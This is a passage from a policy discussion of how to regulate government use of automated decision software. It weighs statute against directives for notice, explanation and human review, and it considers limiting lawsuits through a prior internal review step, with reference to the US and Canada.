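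Dividing the duties between a statute and directives would probably work best. The statute could require agencies to tell people when software contributed to a decision against them, explain its role, and let them ask for a review by someone with the power to change the result. Directives could cover scoring, testing and training, where the rules need frequent revision. The United States already has both, but Congress wrote the inventories and compliance plans into law and left notice and appeals to OMB.

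Enforceable duties would bring more lawsuits, and Canada's Federal Court already has a backlog. A legislature could limit these lawsuits by requiring people to use the agency's own human review first and allowing them to go to court after a short deadline.
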